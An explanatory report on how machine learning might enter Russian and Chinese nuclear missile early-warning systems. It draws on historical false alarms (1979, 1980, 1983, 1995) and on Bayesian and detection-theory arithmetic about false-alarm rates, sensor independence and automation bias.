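# AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear early warning, and the risk of misperception

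## How missile warning works and where AI could enter it

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, communications links and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it to a country's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first of these networks during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China has more recently been building its own. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

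A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by missing a real one. Even when every sensor works, leaders can hold wrong beliefs about what an opponent has done, can do or intends (misperception). Almost nothing is public about artificial intelligence (AI) inside the deployed Russian and Chinese systems, so it is hard to establish whether either country is adding AI to its warning system, or whether doing so makes these errors more or less likely. Much more is known about what any warning system has to do and how much time it has to do it.

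### From launch to impact

The timing of missile warning depends mostly on the physics of missile flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022) divides the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) into three phases. During boost, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket engines burn and produce a bright exhaust plume. In midcourse, the warhead coasts through space among discarded rocket parts and any decoys, for roughly 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and lasts less than a minute.

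The United States has disclosed more about its warning procedures than Russia or China has. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the American procedure for a Russian attack.

About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume from the missile's engines. The data go at once to warning teams at the Pentagon, at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that when the engines stop, the bright heat signature vanishes and the missile can release its warheads and decoys.

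By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America: none, medium or high. If the answer is medium or high, officials alert the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Around minute nine or ten, the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends a response. Other senior officials on the call only listen unless the president asks for their views, and some may not join in time.

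Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so it can follow cold objects long after the engines have shut down. It counts them, and computers use their speed and direction to predict where and when they will land.

The president has until about minute 17 to decide. A launch order then takes a few minutes to reach the crews, who authenticate it, and American ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that this leaves the president two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Blair's schedule allows up to seven minutes, but briefings take up part of that.

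By Blair's timings, the president is already hearing response options when radar data begin to arrive. A false alarm from the satellites could therefore reach the president before any radar data could show that it was false.

Other weapons leave less time for warning, or none. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of American NC3, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks but only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic ones. Hypersonic gliders fly low, and the Mitchell Institute (2022), a US air-power research group, judged that American ground radars cannot track them in time to give warning. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection until they reached their targets.

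### How a detection becomes a warning

The fullest public account of the American rules comes from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through it point by point. The instruction, which STRATCOM may have since replaced, divides missile warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States cares about. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. For North America, the NORAD commander makes the final assessment.

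STRATCOM accepted that operators can adjust the balance between doing these jobs and issuing mistaken reports, but wrote that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A system tuned to catch fainter signals will also react to more things that are not missiles.

How much error is tolerable depends on what people will do with the warning. The same infrared satellites supply data for warnings of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad and of nuclear attacks on the homeland. For the short-range missiles, STRATCOM puts speed first and accepts more false reports, since the usual response is to take cover. For a nuclear attack, it demands that warning be "unambiguous", a standard Hayes doubts real data can often meet.

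The main protection against error is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must each confirm an attack. Sunlight that triggers an infrared detector will not produce a radar echo, nor will a radar fault produce a hot plume. The rule has had exceptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) reports that in the American system of the time, no significant action followed a satellite detection until another source verified it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence".

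Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one assessment. It can make a weak signal clearer, but dual phenomenology only helps if the two confirmations remain independent until they reach the person who relies on them.

Everything so far concerns tactical warning, which is evidence that missiles are already in flight. Strategic warning is evidence that an opponent is preparing to attack, such as submarines leaving port, mobile missiles dispersing, or unusual orders. Official usage can blur the two. STRATCOM defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which may come minutes or days ahead. Herb Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, objected that this wording can cover both strategic and tactical warning.

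### Why launch on warning raises the stakes

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. The US Defense Department calls China's version an early-warning counterstrike. The alternative is to ride out the attack and then retaliate with whatever survives.

Launching early is attractive because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, among the declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019), describes firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American ICBM sites. According to Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), the option was also thought to strengthen deterrence by guaranteeing retaliation, and to make a country less tempted to strike first out of fear of losing its weapons.

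A country that launches on warning decides on sensor data alone. A country that rides out an attack knows the attack is real because warheads have exploded on its territory. It also has time to find mistakes, which is why, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Pentagon officials have periodically stated a preference for retaliation over launch on warning. Submarines make waiting easier. In Blair's sequence, American submarine missiles start launching only at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

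Podvig gives another reason to worry about false warnings. An unauthorised launch or a broken component produces an abnormal sequence of events, which engineers can design safeguards to recognise, but a false warning sets off the same sequence as a real attack, with the command system working exactly as designed. Podvig only partly accepts some analysts' reply that nobody would believe a report of a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime, because relations can deteriorate quickly and a severe enough accident changes the context by itself.

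Podvig argued that upgrading Russia's early-warning system would be more likely to raise the chance of an accident than to lower it. His argument predates modern AI but also applies to it. Leaders who trust their warning system have more reason to act on its alarms, so each false alarm could be more dangerous even if there are fewer of them.

The term "launch under attack" also causes confusion, because Lewis uses it for firing before the warheads land, whereas Hays uses it for waiting until after the first detonations. The two policies place very different demands on the sensors.

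### From fixed rules to machine learning

Automation in this field dates back to at least the late 1950s, when SAGE, an American computer network, began combining data from hundreds of radars to coordinate defence against Soviet bombers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023). Such software follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer sets the threshold above which a reading counts as a detection, and the computer applies it. With machine learning, engineers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. AI augmentation means using such models, rather than fixed rules alone, to detect, classify, combine or interpret warning data.

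*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts rules-based systems, which give consistent results that anyone can reproduce, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain and may not be repeatable. Repeatability is less of a concern for a small image detector with fixed settings, which will normally give the same answer to the same image. The difficulty of explaining its decisions is more serious, because engineers did not write its rules and so cannot read them to find out where it will fail.

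Machine learning could enter the warning chain at seven points.

| Task | Input | Output | Fixed-rule or traditional method | Machine-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting background clutter | Infrared images | Candidate plumes, without glints and other hot spots | Brightness threshold, then a series of rejection tests | Network trained on labelled images |
| Tracking | Detections over time | Position, speed and heading of each object | Equations of motion link points that fit one path | Model scores which detections or tracks are real |
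| Telling warheads from decoys | Radar and infrared readings of a cluster of objects | Probability that each object is a warhead | Comparison with stored signatures | Model learns differences from recorded or simulated flights |
| Predicting the path of gliders | Recent track of a manoeuvring weapon | Likely paths and target areas | Physics formula plus assumed manoeuvres | Network trained on many sample trajectories |
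| Fusing sensors | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | One assessment with a confidence score | Matching by time and place under set rules | Model learns correlations across types of data |
| Spotting attack preparations | Images of bases, signals, reports of movements | Alert about unusual activity | Analysts check lists of indicators | Model flags departures from normal patterns |
| Advising leaders | Threat assessment, state of forces, war plans | Summary, ranked options or a recommendation | Scripted briefings and pre-planned options | Model drafts or ranks options for the case at hand |

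Clutter rejection is the best understood of these, partly because civilians have the same problem. Satellites that detect wildfires also look for small hot spots in infrared images. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes the established method, which compares each spot with its surroundings and then applies rules to discard sun glint and hot surfaces. The paper proposes instead a neural network of less than a megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite. In missile warning, mistaking sunlight for a real target can have grave consequences. In 1983 a Soviet system registered sunlight and clouds as American missiles.

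Tracking gives a second chance to discard false detections, and it can combine learned and fixed methods. *Small Aerial Target Detection for Airborne Infrared Detection Systems using LightGBM* (2024) first used a machine-learning classifier to find small flying objects in infrared video, then applied trajectory constraints to the results. Because real targets, unlike background clutter, move along smooth, continuous paths, the constraints removed false detections and improved precision considerably. The video was filmed from an aircraft, though, and missile plumes seen from orbit may behave differently. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi also suggests that a model could monitor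 the sensors for signs of malfunction.

Separating warheads from decoys matters most to missile defence, which has to choose which objects to intercept. For warning, it mainly affects the estimate of an attack's size. Software cannot tell warheads from decoys if the sensor did not collect the necessary data. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains that trade-offs between frequency and power can restrict a radar to either tracking objects or discriminating among them.

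The old formulas handle gliding weapons badly. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity largely fixes its course, so a few measurements give the impact point, but a glider can still turn. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) combines several kinds of neural network to forecast where a glider will go. It cites an earlier paper on inferring a glider's "attack intention". Inferring intention is more ambitious than predicting a path, since a weapon that can still turn may have several possible targets, some nuclear and some not.

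American plans are most concrete for fusion. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) was seeking bids for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, software to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. DIU wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It also wants each alert to include a confidence score, visible reasoning and a record of where the data came from. The last two requirements matter for dual phenomenology, because an officer who sees only a combined score cannot tell whether it reflects matching detections from two sensors or a high-confidence detection from one.

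Fusion can also mix tactical with strategic warning. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, by Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, treats combining the two across four US commands as a requirement of homeland defence. This is sensible because context helps to interpret a signal. But in a crisis, when signs of preparation are common, that context will make a faulty detection look more credible than it would on a quiet day.

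AI is becoming part of the search for those signs. *Countering missile threats 'left of launch'* (Werner, 2026) describes American work to disrupt missiles before they take off. Officials and companies in that field want to use several types of satellite imagery to track activity at sites of interest. A tracking model can learn from thousands of real rocket launches, but nobody has a set of real preparations for nuclear attack to train or test a model on. Messmer likewise argues that nuclear crises in general are rare and depend on context, and that models trained on other data may misread them.

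Advice to leaders is the hardest use of AI for engineers to check against known answers. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the system may lack. Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for longer discussion among more people. McDonnell and colleagues say that AI could either expand or compress the time for decision. Which one happens depends largely on whether commanders use the minutes saved to deliberate or to respond faster.

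### Automatic launch is a separate matter

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons often fails to separate warning from launch. An automatic launch system fires, or orders others to fire, without a new human decision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a country that fears a first strike on its leaders and communications may want automated retaliation so that it can hit back even if it loses them. Russia's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the usual example.

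A system that launches missiles automatically needs no machine learning, only a few fixed conditions and a radio link. Conversely, a neural network that filters glare out of satellite images has no connection to any missile, and a government could use one while keeping every launch decision in human hands. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch therefore does not restrict the use of AI in warning systems.

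Warning and decision-making are harder to separate in practice. DIU wants alerts that can feed automated command-and-control processes as well as human analysts, although its solicitation does not concern nuclear launch. Under launch on warning, a president with two or three minutes to decide can do little to test a machine's assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could then let the warning software largely determine a decision that a human formally controls.

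## What past false alarms show

Missile warning systems have produced false alarms from the start. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. US Senators Hart and Goldwater reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that American command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the time of their report, there had never been a missile attack conference, the next step up, which includes the president.

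Two of those four alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, are among the best documented anywhere. The best-known Soviet and Russian alarms date from September 1983 and January 1995. The errors behind these alarms arose at different points in the warning chain, and where each one arose largely determines whether better software for recognising missiles would have helped.

### Test data on a live display, 1979

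On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed what looked like an all-out Soviet attack. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre, at its backup, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The warning therefore did not look like a local fault.

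NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display. No sensor had detected anything. Many accounts, including one by the Union of Concerned Scientists, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

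Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a report attached to a White House memo, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars detected none. Brown wrote that officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

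The alarm formally stopped at a threat assessment conference, one level below the president, but it may have come closer to reaching him. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980.

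Accounts of the military response also conflict. Kimball says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown reported this within two weeks of the event, which counts in his account's favour, but he also ran the department whose system had failed.

The Soviet Union had similar accidents. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes one in January 1978, during a demonstration for a visiting Communist Party official at a radar site in the Far East. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. Warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 a Soviet system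 processed an American missile trajectory stored for calibration as if it were real.

### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

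At about 2:26 a.m., according to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. Later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

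Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That call triggered a routine in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. The aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

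Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, identified insufficient software checks of outgoing messages as the underlying cause.

Hart and Goldwater rejected the suggestion that the United States had come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Four years after the audit, however, the GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible if the premature reactions were bomber take-offs and not missile launches. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, raised a more serious objection. As the National Security Archive summarises it, the same fault could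 have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a severe political crisis.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union formally put its Oko warning satellites into service in December 1982. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the Earth. This angle was meant to put enough air in front of the sensors to absorb sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds.

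Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued through space to the sun. High clouds over the base would have had little air above them to absorb the light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment, which occurs near the autumn equinox, they could act as mirrors and reflect a much brighter beam towards the sensors. As one cloud after another reflected the sunlight, the computer reported one launch, then two, and eventually five. The paper presents this explanation as a guess, but it fits the finding of a Soviet commission which, according to Podvig, reportedly concluded that the software had processed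 the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre that night. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Shipler (2022), drawing on Petrov's interview with the *Washington Post*, writes that Petrov spent five minutes trying to make sense of the warnings, put the odds at 50-50, and decided that the alarm was false. His main reason was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, and knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before.

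Shipler and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* add that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. At that point, this was weak evidence against an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that those radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so they would also have detected nothing five minutes into a real attack.

The larger dispute is over how close the alarm came to a launch order. Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. The alarm appears to have gone automatically to the General Staff, as others did fairly regularly, so Petrov was not the only person who could have rejected it. Podvig knows of no evidence that the General Staff's command centre was considering acting on it.

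Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, their next step under the procedure would have been a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels that carry a launch order without giving the order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

Forden, Podvig and colleagues earlier called the Petrov incident "all but disastrous" and said the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. Podvig's later account explains the launch procedure in much more detail, but it rests on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available. Podvig also acknowledges that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning alone. On balance, Petrov's judgement helped, but several more people would probably have had to make mistakes before anyone fired a missile.

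### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, from Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, high enough for the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk to detect it. Officers there saw what looked like a four-stage missile. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and distance resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile.

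Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site.

How high the alarm went is uncertain. Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, wrote that it had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. In 2025 he wrote more cautiously that the information seems to have reached some command centre in Moscow. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the "nuclear suitcase" that connects Russian leaders in an emergency. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials merely demonstrated the device to him that day.

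Russian officials have never published a timeline. According to some American accounts cited by Russia Matters, the Russians realised within minutes that the rocket was no threat, but one American expert wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost started. The Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger* says satellites reassured Russian leaders that they were not under attack, as satellites had reassured American officers in 1979 and 1980.

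The United States had a similar experience in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference.

### Would machine learning have helped?

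A learned filter would have been most likely to help in 1983. The computer reported five launches, but the crew saw none in the picture from the same satellite, so the data probably contained some clue that the algorithm missed and a better algorithm might have used. But the system was in its first autumn of regular service, and engineers may have had no recordings of sunlight reflecting at that angle to train a filter on. A network trained to recognise missile plumes, but never trained on such a reflection, could have reported a launch with high confidence.

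The Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem by adding a second view of the same missile fields. From the following year, according to Forden and colleagues, a satellite over the Atlantic watched them from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. By 2000 Russia had also collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena, the kind of data an engineer would need to train a filter today.

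In 1995 the radar had correctly detected a rocket, so there was no clutter to remove. The rocket was larger than any in the earlier launches from Andøya, so a classifier trained on those would have had no comparable example. One trained on missile flights might well have labeled it a Trident, and that confident label would have done harm by reinforcing the officers' first impression. The officers lacked Norway's notice of the launch. Software that compared detections with a list of announced launches could have supplied it without machine learning, provided that somebody had entered the notice.

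In the American false alarms, the sensors had not reported an attack, so filtering their data could not have prevented the alarms. The 1980 error arose after the analysis, in the equipment that sent out the results. NORAD then added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard calculation that shows whether a message has changed in transit, and stopped testing the lines with blank attack warnings.

An AI classifier could have made the 1979 false alarm worse if officers had relied on it for a second opinion. With no real attacks to learn from, it would have been trained on simulated ones, and could easily have classified the simulation that caused the alarm as real. NORAD responded by moving testing to a separate $16 million facility. It had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

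Sensor fusion could also have hidden the clues that exposed these errors, because a single combined assessment shown at every command post would have left officers less to compare. In 1980 officers became suspicious partly because different command posts were seeing different attacks. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that in 1979 they went back to the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations.

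Past false alarms are an imperfect source of training data because investigators do not always find the cause. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the duty officer held back from a wider alert because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom wrote that a falling Soviet space object now seemed a less probable explanation. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless gave a falling rocket body as the cause. An engineer labelling this event for a training set would have to choose between these accounts.

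Unreliable equipment may have made false alarms less dangerous. Podvig argues that Soviet operators expected faults and so tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Better equipment could weaken that habit, but only experiments can establish by how much.

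### The limits of near misses

These four alarms are a small and unrepresentative sample. Historians know about them because governments released documents, participants gave interviews, or journalists heard about them at the time. The public did not learn of a smaller American false alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the records in 2012. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. Minor incidents would help show how often operators judge alarms correctly, but they are the least likely to have left a public record.

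All four alarms also ended without a launch. Brown took the 1979 alarm as reassurance that people could override computer mistakes, while Sagan took the American alarms as symptoms of deeper flaws in a system whose managers were reluctant to learn from them. The absence of a launch is consistent with both views, since a risky system can get through four alarms by luck.

The same safeguards might not work now. Podvig warns that a Russian move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous than they were under the Soviet procedure. All four alarms predate the use of modern machine learning in warning systems, so any claim about what a classifier would have done is speculative. There is no comparable public record of false alarms for China.

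## What probability and detection theory predict about AI in missile warning

There have been too few historical alarms to show how often a warning system will err or how seriously leaders should take its next alarm. Analysts can instead use probability theory to calculate how strongly an alarm points to a real attack, given the system's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Russia and China do not publish their systems' error rates, so any worked example must use invented figures, but the main results hold for a wide range of them.

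### The detection threshold

A detector gives each reading a score, such as how closely a hot spot in an infrared image resembles a missile plume, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real launches, including faint ones, but also causes more false alarms from glints and sunlit clouds. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argued that nobody can reduce the chance of retaliating when there is no attack without increasing the chance of failing to retaliate when there is one, or the reverse.

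That is true for a given sensor and method of analysis, but a better classifier improves the trade-off. Suppose the scores for clutter and for real plumes each follow a bell curve, and the system initially misses 1 attack in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 check in 100,000. Engineers could lower the threshold by one standard deviation, or install a classifier that moves the two curves one standard deviation further apart.

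| Change | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lower threshold, same classifier | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Better classifier, with the threshold set to cut false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 14 million |
| Better classifier, with the threshold set to cut missed attacks | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Real gains would probably be smaller, because rare events like the cloud reflections of 1983 produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts. The last two rows describe the same software. A government that adopts a better classifier can still have as many false alarms as before if it uses the whole improvement to miss fewer attacks.

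Decision theory has a rule for setting the threshold. It compares how likely a reading is during an attack with how likely it is when there is none. The system should report an attack when

(likelihood of the reading in an attack) / (likelihood without one) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

where p is the chance of an attack before the reading came in. The rarer attacks are, and the worse the consequences of a false alarm, the stronger the evidence has to be.

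Engineers cannot calculate how bad a missed attack or a false alarm would be, because that is a political judgement. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect leaders to set their systems according to how well they tolerate each kind of error. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike loses less by missing an attack, so it can set a high threshold for raising an alarm. One that fears losing its missiles has a reason to accept more false alarms.

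*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who must decide when to alert a superior, and applies the model to the days before Pearl Harbor. Waiting lets the analyst gather more evidence, which lowers the risk of a false alert, but it leaves less time to respond.

### How much an alarm proves

If attacks are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the detector is very accurate. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

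P(attack | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The left-hand side is the probability that an attack is under way, given an alarm. On the right, p is the prior chance of attack, d is the detection rate (the chance of an alarm if there is an attack) and f is the false-alarm rate (the chance of an alarm if there is no attack). All three must refer to the same length of time, say ten minutes.

Suppose p is 1 in 10 million, d is 99.9% and f is 1 in 100,000. The top of the fraction is about 0.0000001 and the bottom about 0.0000101, so the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 1%. A year has about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so this hypothetical system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years and face a real attack roughly once in 190 years, or about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

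The probability that an alarm is real is low almost entirely because of the false-alarm rate, f. Raising the detection rate, d, to 100% would leave that probability at 1%. Cutting f tenfold would raise it to 9%, and f would have to fall a hundredfold before an alarm was as likely to be real as false. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the same pattern for systems that screen large populations for a few targets. If false alerts far outnumber real targets, the value of each alert falls towards zero "even when individual false positives remain rare".

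A machine-learning classifier's confidence score depends on how common attacks were in its training data. If engineers train it on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, its scores are correct only if an attack is as likely as not. For the alarm in the example, such a model would show 99.999% confidence when the correct figure was 1%. Engineers can correct the score if they know p, but they know less about p than about any other number in the calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that there may be so little evidence for these probabilities that the figures are "fuzzy".

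The wording of an alert can also hide the difference between a strong sensor reading and a probable attack. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov recalled that the Soviet system reported a missile strike with the "highest" confidence, while its screen displayed "launch". They suggest that the screen would have been less likely to mislead if it had shown what the sensor measured, a flash, though operators would then have had to interpret it themselves.

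An alarm also contains more detail than a yes or no. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles makes sense in Bayesian terms. A real attack would rarely look like that, so the formula for a five-missile alarm should use a detection rate far below 99.9%.

### Errors that two sensors share

If the system adds a second sensor of the same quality with fully independent errors, both sensors will raise a false alarm in the same ten-minute period only once in 10 billion periods. An alarm from both then means about a 99.9% chance of attack, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology.

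If the sensors instead share a tenth of their false alarms, because some events trigger both at once, joint false alarms become about 10,000 times more common, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 9%. Even a much smaller overlap would greatly reduce that chance.

| Share of false alarms common to both sensors | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
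| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, made the same argument in 1987. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises him as saying that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time, but that if they share a failure mode, the "system may defeat itself". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds that analysts can believe two signals are independent when they are not, since biases and unrecognised assumptions may affect both.

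Infrared satellites and radars share few physical causes of error, but software could introduce other shared causes. Two classifiers may have the same blind spots if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks. If a satellite alert prompts the radar software to lower its detection threshold for that patch of sky, a false confirmation becomes more likely. A fusion model may also count one odd event as two pieces of evidence. Hays warns that the speed of automation could lead a system to bypass the corroborating sensors. The problem may be worse for China. According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), China probably lacks dual phenomenology and is looking to technology to reduce false alarms.

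False signs of an attack can also enter a warning system after the sensors, as test data did in 1979. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken that alarm for a real attack, because realistic test data contain everything the sensors would report in one, and only someone who looked beyond the data could tell the difference. This claim is too strong, because the AI's data sources matter as much as the model. An AI that received only the contaminated feed would have been fooled, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found, as the officers did, that they were detecting nothing.

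### The same alarm in a crisis

Suppose that relations collapse and the chance of attack in any ten minutes rises to 1 in 1,000. An alarm from a single sensor, which meant a 1% chance of attack on a quiet day, now means about a 99% chance, even though the sensor, the software and the reading are unchanged.

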